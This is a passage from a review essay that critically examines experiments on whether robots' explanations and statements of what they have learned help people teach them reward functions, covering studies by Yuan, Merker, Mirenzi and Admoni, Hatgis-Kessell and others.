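Participants could also have set the sliders to their own assigned weights instead of estimating the robot's. Because τ doesn't depend on which set of weights comes first, their understanding score would then have equaled the robot's recovery score, which at the end averaged 0.2 in the proposal-only group, 0.4 in the brief group and 0.5 in the full group. The groups rank in the same order in the published results for understanding. A reanalysis could check for this by comparing each participant's slider settings with both the robot's weights and the assigned weights.

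### Why better understanding did not clearly improve recovery

If the argument for explanations is right, people who understand the robot better should also teach it better. The full group seems to have understood the scouts better than the brief group, but its scouts did not learn significantly more. Yuan and colleagues suggest two possible reasons.

One possible explanation is that participants had to read messages from three scouts and study a changing map, which may have left them too little attention to use the extra detail when they chose their answers. The other is that the accept and reject buttons were too crude. Each round had only eight possible answers, so people could find the best one with a limited understanding of the scouts, and they had no way to convey anything more they knew to the learner.

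The yes-or-no buttons could convey enough information to specify how a participant ranked the four goals. There are 24 possible orders, which takes fewer than five bits to specify, and participants gave about 48 answers over the game. Knowing more about the robot matters only if it would change any of those answers. A safety-first commander who sees a route that ignores three suspicious devices will reject it whether the scouts put 40% or 60% of the weight on time. Knowing the exact figure would help only if the commander could reply "less weight on time", or was willing to reject an acceptable route to make a point.

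The two reasons lead to different predictions. If attention was the problem, full explanations should do better than brief ones on a simpler map or with a single scout. If the buttons were the problem, full explanations should do better when people can give more detailed feedback, even on the same map. All participants in the Scout Exploration experiment had the same map and buttons, so its results can't distinguish between the two reasons, but an experiment that varied both the map and the feedback could.

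The timing of the results suggests that explanations may have helped the robots without improving people's understanding of them. The groups already differed in recovery by the 25% point, when the difference was largest. Yuan and colleagues report a difference in understanding only from the 50% point, and the brief group did not surpass the proposal-only group in understanding until the end, long after its robots had finished learning. Understanding that appeared this late seems unlikely to have caused better teaching in the first four rounds.

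A simpler account is that brief explanations helped people judge the routes. People cannot easily tell from a coloured line on a partly hidden map whether a route is unusually fast or thorough, and the brief message gave them that information. This would also explain why the extra panel added little, since people already had the most useful fact about the route.

Yuan and colleagues argue instead that explanations helped people understand the scouts' current estimate and respond to it better, which then improved the estimate. The timing does not rule this out. Participants had set the sliders only about twice by the 25% point, and four sliders are a noisy measure, so an early difference in understanding could have gone unnoticed. But the experiment provides no evidence that better understanding helped the robots learn.

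### The excluded participants

Before the game, participants took a quiz on the rules and the screen. Yuan and colleagues dropped anyone who failed it twice or took more than 20 minutes to get started. Of the 167 people who passed, they excluded 19 who failed an attention check during the game and then another 13 as outliers, which left 135 for the analysis.

| | Proposal-only | Brief explanation | Full explanation | Total |
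|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the quiz | 56 | 53 | 58 | 167 |
| Passed the attention checks | 49 | 47 | 52 | 148 |
| Remained after removal of outliers | 45 | 45 | 45 | 135 |

The attention checks removed seven, six and six people from the three groups, so they are unlikely to have favoured any group. The removal of outliers is a bigger concern, because Yuan and colleagues identified them by their alignment scores, the outcome being studied. They removed four outliers from the proposal-only group, two from the brief group and seven from the full group.

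Under their rule, a score is an outlier if it lies outside the middle half of the scores by more than 1.5 times the width of that half. One outlier at any point in the game was enough to remove someone.

This kind of rule can favour a group that is doing well. Suppose the middle half of the full group scored between 0.33 and 0.67. The lower limit would then be −0.17 and the upper limit 1.17, which nobody can reach because τ stops at 1. The rule could remove participants whose robots learned badly but none whose robots learned well. The rule also makes each group look more uniform than it was, which raises the F value.

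The table gives a rough estimate of how much this could matter by adding the 13 outliers back to the rounded final averages, under different assumptions about their scores.

| Assumed final τ of the removed participants | Proposal-only | Brief explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published, without them | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0 in every group | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 in proposal-only, −0.5 in the others | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
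| 1 in proposal-only, −1 in the others | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Both explanation groups still do better than the proposal-only group in the worst case, but the differences are then too small to count as evidence. The worst case is very unlikely, because every removed participant would need to have the least favourable score possible. The full group's small lead over the brief group is less robust, and almost disappears under the milder of the two unfavourable assumptions.

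Yuan and colleagues should have reported results for all 148 participants who passed the attention checks, as well as for the 135. They deposited the study's code and data in the public Dryad repository, so other researchers can run this analysis.

A few more scores are missing from the tests of understanding. The degrees of freedom, which depend on sample size, imply that only 43 participants in the proposal-only group and 43 in the full group had a score at the end of the game. The comparisons between start and end included 39 and 40 participants from those groups, respectively. No scores were missing from the brief group of 45. The main text does not explain the missing scores. They are probably too few to affect the comparison between full explanations and proposals alone, but they could affect results with p-values as close to the threshold as 0.026 and 0.031.

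### Tied weights

The recovery scores also depend on how the study handled goals with equal weights, and the main text gives no rule for such ties.

The statistical comparison of recovery at the start and end of the game included all 45 people in each group, so everyone had a starting score. But the scouts started with equal weights, for which τ-b is undefined. The study must therefore have used τ-a, broken ties by some rule, replaced undefined scores with a number, or taken the first score after the scouts had already learned something.

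Ties may also have limited the scores. At least two of the seven value functions contained a tie. If a function with one dominant goal gave the other three equal weight, the best possible τ-a was 0.5. If every goal that could be tied was tied, the highest possible average across the seven functions would be about 0.55. The full group's 0.5 would then be close to the maximum, and full explanations could not have done much better than brief ones, however useful they were. The limit was probably not this severe, because the scale on Gao's graph runs up to 0.9, which would be odd if no robot could score above 0.67.

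Value functions were assigned at random, so ties are unlikely to have produced the advantage of explanations over proposals alone. But with seven functions and 45 people in a group, each function went to only six or seven people per group. One group could easily have ended up with more of the functions that were hard to score well on. The published analysis compares the groups without accounting for value function. Including it would remove this source of noise and show whether explanations helped with all seven functions or only some.

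*Learning How and Why* (Edmonds, 2021), a dissertation by another of the study's authors, reports an earlier version of the experiment that avoided the problem of ties. This version, with 35 participants, measured the straight-line distance between the scouts' weights and the assigned weights, which is well defined even when some weights are equal. As the game went on, scouts that gave explanations got closer to the assigned weights than scouts that only made proposals. The same research group ran both studies with much the same game, so this is not an independent replication, but it does suggest that the benefit of explanations is not just a product of using τ.

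## Is a better result due to the person or to the learning algorithm?

All three groups in the scout experiment used the same learner, so one group's robots could only have learned better because people gave different answers. An experiment that adds explanations and changes the learner at the same time cannot support that conclusion, because the new learner might have done just as well without the explanations.

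In a May 2026 study by Merker and colleagues, a robot arm estimated the reward better when it named the part of the task it was unsure about than when it named nothing. The researchers had also changed the learning algorithm in that condition, though, and their own check suggests that most of the improvement depended on this change.

### Unimportant or merely neglected

In the earlier example, someone carries a coffee cup past a laptop at varying distances. An ordinary learner infers that the person hardly cares about the distance, even if they were just too busy keeping the cup upright to pay attention to it.

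Merker and colleagues' method starts by measuring how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. What counts as a lot of variation depends on the feature, so they simulated some demonstrators who cared about each feature and others who ignored it, and recorded the variance $\sigma_i^2$ that each kind produced. For every possible set of neglected features, the robot then calculates

$$P(\text{set} \mid \text{variances}) \propto P(\text{set}) \prod_i P(\sigma_i^2 \mid \text{feature } i \text{ attended to or neglected})$$

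and chooses the most probable set. Suppose the observed variance in laptop distance is eight times as likely from someone who ignored the laptop as from someone who attended to it. If the robot considered both equally likely beforehand, it now puts the probability of neglect at 89%.

High variance does not show why a feature was neglected, so the robot tells the person "I am uncertain how to handle" the feature and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it.

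The learner then treats the two sets of demonstrations differently. It uses a noisily rational model with a separate reliability $\beta_i$ for each feature:

$$P(\text{path}) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, w_i\, f_i(\text{path})\Big)$$

| Feature | Reliability in the first demonstrations | Reliability in the new demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| The one the robot named | Low | High |
| All the others | High | Low |

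Suppose ten early demonstrations pass the laptop at an average of 30 cm, and three new ones pass it at 50 cm. A learner that treats all 13 alike fits their overall average of about 35 cm. If the low reliability is close to zero, the weighted learner fits the 50 cm and gives almost no weight to the earlier distances. It also gives almost no weight to how the person held the cup in the new demonstrations, because it assumes they were thinking about the laptop.

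In simulations, this method recovered the reward faster than asking about features at random, and came close to a version given information about which features the demonstrator had neglected. But the simulated demonstrators always focused on whatever the robot asked about, and real people might not.

### The experiment with a real robot arm

Twelve people guided a Franka robot arm by hand to show it how to move a mug to the edge of a table. The experimenters told them that the mug should stay upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people, and repeated these goals before each condition. Every participant completed all three conditions, with two people in each of the six possible orders. In each condition, participants practised and then gave three demonstrations for a robot that mishandled its distance from people and three for one that mishandled its distance from a laptop.

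The researchers added each participant's demonstrations to a fixed initial set, learned a reward from the combination, and measured the change in normalised reward.

| Condition | What the robot did before the demonstrations | Average change in normalised reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | Asked for a demonstration | −0.018 |
| Rollout | Showed the movement it currently thought best, then asked | −0.016 |
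| Explanation | Named the feature it was unsure about, then asked | +0.021 |

The explanation condition did significantly better than each of the others (p < 0.001), which did not differ from each other. Extra demonstrations without a named feature made the robot slightly worse. The explanation condition's advantage over the unguided condition was small, at 0.039, or about 4% of the range between the worst and best test movements. Workload and overall preference did not differ significantly between the conditions.

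### What the researchers' own check found

The −0.018 and −0.016 come from a learner that treated all demonstrations alike, while the +0.021 comes from the weighted learner. Merker and colleagues justify using different learners by pointing out that the robot had told people what to focus on only in the explanation condition. In the other two conditions, participants might have been focusing on any of the four goals.

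To separate the effect of the explanation from that of the weighting, they also ran the ordinary learner on the demonstrations from the explanation condition. The average change fell from +0.021 to −0.017, almost the same as in the other conditions. So of the 0.039 advantage over the unguided condition, 0.001 came from adding the explanation and 0.038 from then changing the learner.

They then applied the weighting in every condition. The gap narrowed substantially, and no difference between conditions was significant (all p ≥ 0.183), although the trend still favoured explanations. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that explanations affected recovery beyond the effect of the weighting, but with 12 participants it can't rule this out.

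The argument for weighting only the explanation condition also justifies only part of the weighting. The robot needs to have given an explanation to presume that the new demonstrations focus on the laptop. But once it has detected neglect of the laptop, it can discount the early laptop distances whether or not it says anything to the person. A fairer comparison would have discounted those distances in all three conditions.

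The explanations changed what people demonstrated. Participants mostly reported emphasising the named feature, whereas after watching a rollout they often misidentified the problem. They also differed more from one another on the features the robot had not named. When it asked about its distance from people, for example, the standard deviation of participants' average laptop scores was 3.36 times as large as in the unguided condition. This helps explain why the choice of learner mattered so much. An ordinary learner treats less care over an unnamed feature, such as the cup, as evidence that the feature matters less, while the weighted learner accounts for this lapse in care.

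Participants interpreted the robot's request differently. When it said it was unsure about the laptop, some people kept the mug as far away as possible, while others showed a safe working distance and went closer than they had in the other conditions. The average laptop score barely changed, from 0.378 in the unguided condition to 0.380. The true reward in this experiment increased with distance from the laptop without limit, so it penalised the second group for a sensible reading of the request.

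A robot that names a neglected feature and adjusts its learner accordingly still does better than a robot that does neither, which is useful to someone building a robot. Merker and colleagues also claim that explanations led people to provide more informative demonstrations, but the check does not support that for an ordinary learner.

Even the remaining result depends on favourable conditions. The named feature was always the correct one, and the initial demonstrations were fixed, so the experiment did not test whether the robot can detect which feature a person has neglected. Because the experimenters told everyone that all four goals mattered, it also did not test whether the method can tell neglect from indifference. Someone who does not care about the laptop might still steer around it if a robot asks them to focus on it. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether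 the feature matters.

### Crossing the explanation with the learner

The general remedy is a two-by-two design, which tests each learner with and without the explanation. The invented scores below are average cosines between the true and learned weights. Each row shows a different possible scenario.

| What helps | No explanation, ordinary learner | No explanation, new learner | Explanation, ordinary learner | Explanation, new learner |
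|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the explanation | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Only the new learner | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Each separately | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Only the two together | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

If a study ran only the first and last versions, the improvement would be 0.16 in every row, so the results could not distinguish between the rows.

With all four versions, researchers can calculate the main effect of the explanation, which is its average benefit across the two learners, and the main effect of the learner, which is its average benefit with and without the explanation. The interaction is the difference between the explanation's benefit with the new learner and its benefit with the ordinary one:

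| What helps | Main effect of explanation | Main effect of learner | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the explanation | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the new learner | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Each separately | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Only the two together | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

The last two rows have the same main effects but lead to different decisions. If the explanation and the new learner each help separately, a designer who can only use the ordinary learner should still add the explanation and can expect to gain 0.08. If they help only together, the explanation adds nothing with the ordinary learner and 0.16 with the new one, so the main effect of 0.08 doesn't match the gain with either learner. When the interaction is substantial, researchers should report the explanation's effect separately for each learner.

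Merker and colleagues' averages look most like the second or fourth row, because the explanation had almost no effect with the ordinary learner. The gap was narrower with the weighted learner, which suggests the second row, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out the fourth. A larger study would be worthwhile because if the second row is correct, the robot could skip the explanation.

If people give all their demonstrations before the robot learns anything, a crossed design doesn't need more participants, because researchers can run both learners on the same recordings. But in a task like the scout game, the learner determines which routes the robot proposes next and what it says about them, so researchers have to assign separate participants to each of the four versions.

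### A crossed comparison with real demonstrations

In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues varied only what they told participants. Participants moved across a grid of coloured tiles to a goal. Each of three colours was either safe or lost them two points, so there were eight possible reward functions. One group just earned points. The researchers told the other group that someone else would watch their moves, apply what the moves taught them to a different grid, and add to the participant's bonus.

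The 58 people in the analysis earned about as many points with an audience as without one, but those with an audience took more informative paths. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times in the other group, often looping between safe colours to show that they were safe. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm recovered the true reward better from their demonstrations. Because the same algorithm was used for both groups, the improvement came from the people.

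In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) turned this question into a two-by-two comparison by running two learners on the same data. The "literal" learner assumes people are just doing the task, while the "pedagogic" learner assumes they are choosing moves to teach the learner. In theory, the pedagogic learner should do best with people who are teaching and worst with people who are not.

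The second prediction held up. The pedagogic learner did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal learner did with people who were teaching. But even with people who were trying to teach, the pedagogic learner did slightly worse than the literal one, though not significantly. One reason is that people vary. The pedagogic model was the better description of only 70% of the participants who were asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, while the literal learner's hardly changed. That drop was too small to explain the whole result, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

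The scouts' level-2 update also assumes the person is teaching. Every group's scouts used this update, which kept the comparison between explanations fair, but the size of the benefit may still be specific to this learning algorithm. If explanations made more commanders behave like teachers, the explanations might help less with a learner that takes each answer literally.

Guidance on how to teach can also improve robot learning, even when the robot doesn't report what it has learned. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) gave novices such guidance and had them teach a motor skill with only eight demonstrations. The guidance improved robot learning by 89% on the skill they practised and by 70% on skills they had not seen.

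### Teaching people to fit the learner

An explanation may improve results even when the learning algorithm and what people want stay the same, simply by leading people to give feedback in the way the algorithm is designed to interpret. The algorithm then makes fewer mistakes when inferring what they want.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to produce this effect deliberately in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Participants learned the scoring rules of a delivery game and then compared pairs of short routes. In one type of comparison, one van has collected more points so far, while the other has made better decisions and can still finish with a higher score. A learning algorithm may assume that people choose by the score so far or by how far each route departs from the best play. *Models of human preference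 for learning reward functions* compares these two assumptions.

The researchers tried three ways to move people towards one assumption or the other. They displayed the relevant number beside each route, trained people to work it out and choose by it, or only reworded the question. The original question was "Which path do you prefer?" The version for the score so far was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the version for departure from the best play was "Which path reflects better decision-making?" They also repeated the training experiment, using a new game for the comparisons. The table shows how often people's choices matched each rule.

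| Intervention | Rule | People (intervention / control) | Match in control group | Match with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the number | Score so far | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Display the number | Departure from best play | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Train people | Score so far | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Train people | Departure from best play | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Train, then switch games | Score so far | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
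| Train, then switch games | Departure from best play | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Reword the question | Score so far | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Reword the question | Departure from best play | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

All the increases were statistically significant, but the two small decreases were not. The tests treated each choice as a separate observation, though in the smaller experiments each group's choices came from only nine or ten people. The evidence is therefore weaker than the p-values suggest. In a further experiment with random teleportation, rewording the question did not significantly move people towards the intended rule.

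People followed the rules without necessarily believing in them. On a 1-to-7 scale of how often they agreed with their rule, those trained to choose by the score so far averaged 4.2, compared with 6.3 for those trained to choose by departure from the best play. The first group's choices still matched their rule three-quarters of the time.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that the interventions changed how people expressed their preferences, not the preferences themselves. This is plausible because everyone learned the same scoring rules, and the analysis excluded people who did not understand them. But the experiment did not measure participants' values separately, so it cannot show that the same would hold for values people already hold.

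Most of the interventions led to better learned rewards, but training people on the score so far was an exception. It made their choices fit the learner's assumption much better, yet the robot that learned from those choices performed comparatively poorly. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of identifying the reward from that kind of choice. How well the robot recovers the reward therefore has to be measured separately from how well people's choices fit the learner's model.

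This account fits both of the main experiments on explanations fairly well. The learner in the scout game assumes that people judge a route by how well it serves each goal, so the game's brief messages are similar to showing the number beside each route. In Merker and colleagues' experiment, asking people to focus on one feature made them less consistent on the others, as the weighted learner assumes. Neither effect requires the person to understand what the robot currently values.

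A mismatch between people and the learner's model of them can do serious harm if nobody corrects it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of a person who chooses vegetables over ice cream for their health. An assistant that assumes they enjoy the taste will keep serving vegetables, when it should look for healthier ice cream.

Marklund and colleagues also analyse a simple task in which a robot must pass through an unpleasant intermediate state, with a reward of −1, to reach a very valuable goal. The person prefers moves into the intermediate state because it leads to the goal. A learner that ignores the future assigns a high value to the state itself, so the robot stays there forever, which is the worst possible behaviour. They prove that unlimited comparisons of single moves do not correct this error. An explanation that only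 made the person's choices more consistent would increase the learner's confidence in the wrong answer.

Researchers could distinguish this account from the argument for explanations by adding a group that gets advice about giving feedback but no information about the robot. In the search task, the advice could be "judge each route only by the time, exploration, safety checks and resources it offers". If this group's robots learn as well as those that state their current weights, people did not need to know the weights to teach better.

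Researchers could also train several learners on the same recorded answers, each using a different model of how people give feedback. If an explanation made the answers more informative about people's values, most of the learners should recover those values more accurately. If it only taught people to answer the way one learner's model predicts, the improvement should largely disappear with the other learners.

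## Does it help when the robot states what it has learned?

Even perfectly consistent feedback wastes a round of teaching if the robot has already learned the point. An understanding statement is meant to prevent this by giving the teacher an accurate picture of what the robot knows. In the largest experiment on such statements, they helped people teach, but only a little. On the measure that best reflects the teacher's own work, statements designed to correct the teacher's mistakes were not clearly better than a plain summary of the robot's estimate.

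People form ideas about what a robot is learning even when it doesn't tell them. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) groups 20 robot-teaching studies by how often the robot updated what it knew. In three studies where the robot learned nothing from the person, people still took its gaze and scripted reactions as signs of learning, and they adjusted their timing and exaggerated their movements for it.

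People can also underestimate what a robot has learned. *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2025) is a short proposal without data from people. It describes a game in which a person teaches a robot to sort cards into piles. If the robot comments on the third pile while the teacher is working on the first, the teacher may conclude that the robot has not understood the first pile and go over it again. To prevent this, the paper suggests that the robot begin each comment with "I know", "I think" or "I'm unsure if".

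### What a round of teaching is worth

In Mirenzi and Admoni's method, the teacher builds a preference pair, which consists of two arrangements of a table with one marked as better. Each pair is a cut through the space of possible weights. With only two features, and weights scaled to length one, every possible set of weights $x$ is a direction on a circle. If $a$ is the difference between the features of the better arrangement and those of the worse one, the preference fits the weights only if

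$$a \cdot x \geq 0$$

This holds for half of the circle, so the learner can rule out any directions in the other half that it was still considering. If the cut rules out a share $V$ of the remaining possibilities, it provides

$$b = -\log_2(1 - V)$$

bits of information. Ruling out half gives one bit, and ruling out three quarters gives two.

Suppose the robot has narrowed the weights down to directions between 0° and 180°, all equally likely, and the true direction is just past 135°. If the robot picks the question, its best choice is to split the range at 90°, which rules out half of the directions whatever the answer is. A teacher who knows the true direction can split the range at 135°, which leaves only the last quarter.

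The robot could also ask about the cut at 135°, but given what it knows, it would have only a one-in-four chance of gaining two bits of information and a three-in-four chance of gaining just 0.42, for an average of 0.81.

Bits measure how many possibilities have been ruled out, which is not quite the same as how close the learner is to the true weights. If a cut rules out a large region that contained some fairly good weights, the learner's expected alignment can fall. Mirenzi and Admoni therefore treat a certain number of bits as necessary but not sufficient for good recovery.

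### How the teacher's picture goes out of date

Suppose a second teacher was out of the room when the first made the cut at 135°. The robot is considering 45° of the circle, but the second teacher thinks it is still considering all 180°. Mirenzi and Admoni call this gap teacher-model drift and measure it in bits. Here it is $\log_2(180/45)$, or two bits.

The second teacher also knows the true direction, so they choose the same cut, at 135°. They expect it to remove two bits of the robot's uncertainty, but it rules out nothing the robot is actually considering.

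Every pair a teacher misses adds its bits to the drift, and every accurate statement from the robot removes some. The wasted round also reduces drift, since the second teacher's picture is now correct, but a statement does this without using up a round of teaching. This accounting is exact only if teachers make no mistakes and the learner completely discards the weights they rule out. The learner in Mirenzi and Admoni's simulations and experiment only made those weights less likely.

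### Summarising or correcting

The robot's statements take the same form as the teacher's pairs, showing two arrangements and marking the one the robot has learned to prefer. Mirenzi and Admoni compared two ways of choosing which pairs the robot shows.

An average-belief statement gives the half of the circle centred on the robot's average estimate. In the example, the average is 157.5°, so the half starts at 67.5°. The second teacher can rule out everything below 67.5°, which recovers 0.68 of the two bits. But they now think the robot is considering 67.5° to 180°, and the cut at 135° still seems to remove 60% of that range, so they still waste the round.

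To choose a corrective statement, the robot has to work out what this particular teacher has got wrong about what it has learned. This requires a second-order theory of mind, the ability to reason about what someone believes about another's beliefs. Among the statements that are true of its own estimate, the robot picks the one that would remove the most from the teacher's picture of that estimate. Here that is the half starting at 135°, which recovers both bits. The teacher can now see that the problem is on the other side, and a cut from there would rule out nearly everything that is left.

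The robot cannot observe what the teacher believes, so it infers this from the pairs the teacher gave and the statements the teacher saw. It assumes that the teacher drew the same conclusions from these as the robot would, but a person may not.

Mirenzi and Admoni simulated four teachers who took turns of two rounds each. To reach an expected alignment of 0.8, a robot that chose its own questions needed about 1.6 rounds per weight, and one with perfectly informed teachers needed about 0.8. Drift raised the teachers' figure to 1.1, and corrective statements lowered it to 0.95, undoing about half of the increase. For a task with 20 weights, that is about 32 rounds when the robot chose its own questions, 16 with perfectly informed teachers, 22 with drift, and 19 with drift and corrective statements. Average-belief statements helped with 10 weights but were no better than silence with 20 or more.

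### The table-setting experiment

Mirenzi and Admoni then recruited people online to teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. They kept 101 participants after excluding five who took more than 100 minutes. Each participant saw a picture of the correct arrangement. The reward had nine weights, three for each object. An object's three weights together set its best position and how much it matters if the object is somewhere else.

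Every participant taught under all the conditions, in a balanced order, with 16 rounds in each block. Participants alternated with a simulated co-teacher every two rounds, so they taught half of the rounds themselves. A screen hid the co-teacher's work and told participants only that someone had taught the robot in the meantime. The co-teacher always knew exactly what the robot had learned.

In one block the robot made no statements. In the other two, it began each of the participant's rounds with an average-belief or a corrective statement, and the participant had to complete the sentence "The robot believes ..." before continuing, though "not sure" was an acceptable answer. The two kinds of statement looked the same and came with the same instructions. Participants in the silent block had nothing to read or restate, so comparing the two kinds of statement is a cleaner test of content than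 comparing either with silence. This comparison controls for the effect of reading and restating a statement, as a placebic message would in other designs.

The table gives the effect size $d_z$, the average difference between two conditions divided by the standard deviation of that difference across people. The p-values are Holm-corrected.

| Measure | Corrective against no statements | Corrective against average-belief |
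|---|---|---|
| Final expected alignment | 0.30 (p = 0.006) | 0.24 (p = 0.018) |
| Regret removed in the participant's own rounds | 0.24 (p = 0.038) | 0.07 (p = 0.476) |

These effects are small. If the differences follow a bell curve, a $d_z$ of 0.30 means that about 62% of participants ended up with a better-aligned robot when it made corrective statements than when it made none. A $d_z$ of 0.07 means that about 53% did.

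### Why the second measure says more about the person

Final alignment depends on all 16 rounds, including the eight taught by a flawless co-teacher. Suppose regret starts at 10 in two blocks, and the participant removes 2 points in each. If the co-teacher removes 5 points in the first block and 6 in the second, regret ends at 3 in the first and 2 in the second, even though the participant taught no better. Participants might have left the co-teacher more useful gaps to fill, which would benefit the team, but the difference could also be luck. Counting only the regret removed during the participant's own rounds solves most of this problem, but not all of it, because a participant cannot fix a mistake that the co-teacher has already fixed.

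Regret also suits this task better than alignment. The picture shows only where each object belongs, though Mirenzi and Admoni assume that it gave participants the true weights. Participants could not tell from it whether a misplaced cup is worse than a misplaced fork. Unlike regret, alignment penalises a robot that gets this wrong even if it puts everything in the right place.

The two measures therefore differ in what they count and in whose rounds they cover, and the experiment cannot show which difference matters. Adding up the gains in alignment during participants' own rounds would help separate the effects of the two differences. The results also conflict less than the p-values suggest, because with 101 people the 95% confidence interval around the 0.07 runs from roughly −0.13 to 0.27, which includes the 0.24 found for alignment.

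Nearly equal results from the two kinds of statement would not be surprising, since the task had nine weights and, in simulations, average-belief statements still worked with 10. The case for modelling the teacher is strongest in larger tasks, which nobody has yet tried with people.

After each of their turns, participants rated how much the robot had learned about each object, but Mirenzi and Admoni do not report whether the robot's statements made those ratings more accurate.

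### Allowing for the teacher's biases

A teacher who has been present the whole time can still misjudge what the robot has learned. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, studied this with a card-sorting task. One rule might be that red cards go in the first bin, blue cards in the second, and green cards in either. The robot knows the rule concerns colour, fill, number or shape, which makes 24 possible rules.

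People who teach this rule tend to keep placing red and blue cards because those look most like the rule. This representativeness heuristic leads them to neglect cards that would rule out shape or number. Confirmation bias adds to the problem, since teachers expect the robot to talk about red and blue and may not understand why it mentions diamonds.

The robot keeps several models of its teacher, with different degrees of bias, and gives more weight to those that predict the cards the teacher places. When it detects a probable misunderstanding, it makes its usual comment and also states what it has learned so far. For example, it might tell the teacher that they seem to be teaching a rule about shape, but that it has not yet ruled out fill.

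Thirty people each taught three versions of the robot in person. Only the full version had a model of the teacher. The other two also sometimes made two comments at once, so that the full version would not do better simply by talking more. One did so when the full version would have, and the other did so at random. Callaghan and colleagues scored each card by how much the robot learned from it, as a share of what it could have learned from the best card available.

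After a double comment, people chose more informative cards with the full version than with either of the other two. The published test statistics correspond to a $d_z$ of about 0.6 in both comparisons. For the comparison with random timing, Callaghan and colleagues had to drop that version's early rounds, when almost any card is informative. The comparison with matched timing did not need this adjustment, so it is more convincing.

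The gain in speed was much less clear. People placed fewer cards before successfully ending the session than with the matched version (p < 0.044), but the overall test across the three versions did not reach significance. Session length and thinking time did not differ. A session could end only once the robot knew the rule, so the study could detect faster learning but not better recovery of the rule by the end.

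An effect of 0.6 on the next card is compatible with an effect of 0.3 or less at the end of a block, because one good card matters less once later cards have provided the same information. Both experiments come from Henny Admoni's group at Carnegie Mellon University, though, so they are not independent confirmation of each other.

### Questions that show what the robot knows

A robot can also reveal what it has learned without stating it. In their 2023 review, Habibian and colleagues distinguish explicit signals from implicit ones, which people pick up by watching what the robot shows them. The robot's questions are one kind of implicit signal. Suppose a robot knows that dishes should go in a stack but not how high to carry them. Its most informative question may ask a person to compare a low path that ends at the stack with a high path that ends somewhere else. A person who sees this question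 will think the robot is still confused about stacking.

Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, had the robot choose the question with the highest value of

$$\text{information gained} + \lambda \times \text{probability the person assigns to what the robot has actually learned}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much revealing matters. To predict what a person will conclude, the robot assumes that they remember the last few questions and take any feature that varies between the options as one it is unsure about. In the example, it would show two paths that both end at the stack, one low throughout and one that starts high.

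Their first online survey, with 50 people, supported that assumption. After watching the robot ask three questions, people could tell which features it was unsure about. In simulations, the robot learned no faster from questions chosen only to reveal what it had learned than from random ones. Questions chosen to be both revealing and informative taught it as fast as those chosen only to be informative.

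Ten people then taught a real robot arm three tasks with each type of question. They found the combined questions easier to answer and more revealing, but rated the robot's learned behaviour about the same (p = 0.233). Habibian and colleagues conclude that the robot learned just as efficiently, but a study of ten people could easily miss a moderate difference.

In the second in-person study, ten new participants could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready, up to a limit of 12 questions. The robot was usually ready after two to four. People stopped after about six combined questions, but answered all 12 when the questions were purely informative. In another task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. People noticed this only when the robot asked combined questions.

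### Where the findings agree

In all of these experiments, people taught differently when they could see what the robot had learned. Depending on the experiment, they chose more informative cards, reduced regret more, or stopped sooner. There is less evidence that the robot ended up with a better estimate, and an older experiment suggests why.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, asked 87 people online to teach a virtual learner to sort objects into three bins. Some objects belonged in the nearest bin and others in the bin of the same shape. Each person was randomly assigned to teach one of three learners. In the version with feedback, the learner moved to the bin where it expected each object to go before the object was put in.

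| Learner | Effect of feedback on what it learned |
|---|---|
| Started out strongly favouring the nearest bin | Better |
| Started out with no preference | No difference |
| Could not perceive shape | Worse |

With the first learner, people saw the error and gave more examples of the shape rule. With the second, feedback helped people understand the learner more accurately, but their teaching was already good enough. With the third, they saw the error and kept trying to correct it, although no example could fix it. Everyone taught without feedback first, so practice may have contributed to the improvement, but it alone would not explain why only the first learner benefited.

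Huang and colleagues repeated the test of the first learner with 17 students and a real robot that looked at the bin it expected. The robot learned better with the gaze only from the nine students who worked out what it meant. The other eight took it for a nod or thought the robot was watching the object.

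## What do tests of understanding and ratings of trust or effort add?

The researchers could explain the mixed results of the gaze experiment only because they asked students what they thought the gaze meant. Recovery scores alone would have shown that the robot learned well from some people and badly from others, but not why.

The evidence is against using tests of understanding or questionnaires instead of measuring recovery, even though they are much quicker to run than a full teaching session. People can understand a robot better without teaching it clearly better, as the full-explanation group in the scout game seems to have done. They can also be satisfied with an explanation that contains no information, like the placebic messages about retirement benefits. These measures are more useful for working out why recovery changed, how much effort the explanations took, and whether people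 trust a robot that learned badly.

### Three tests of understanding

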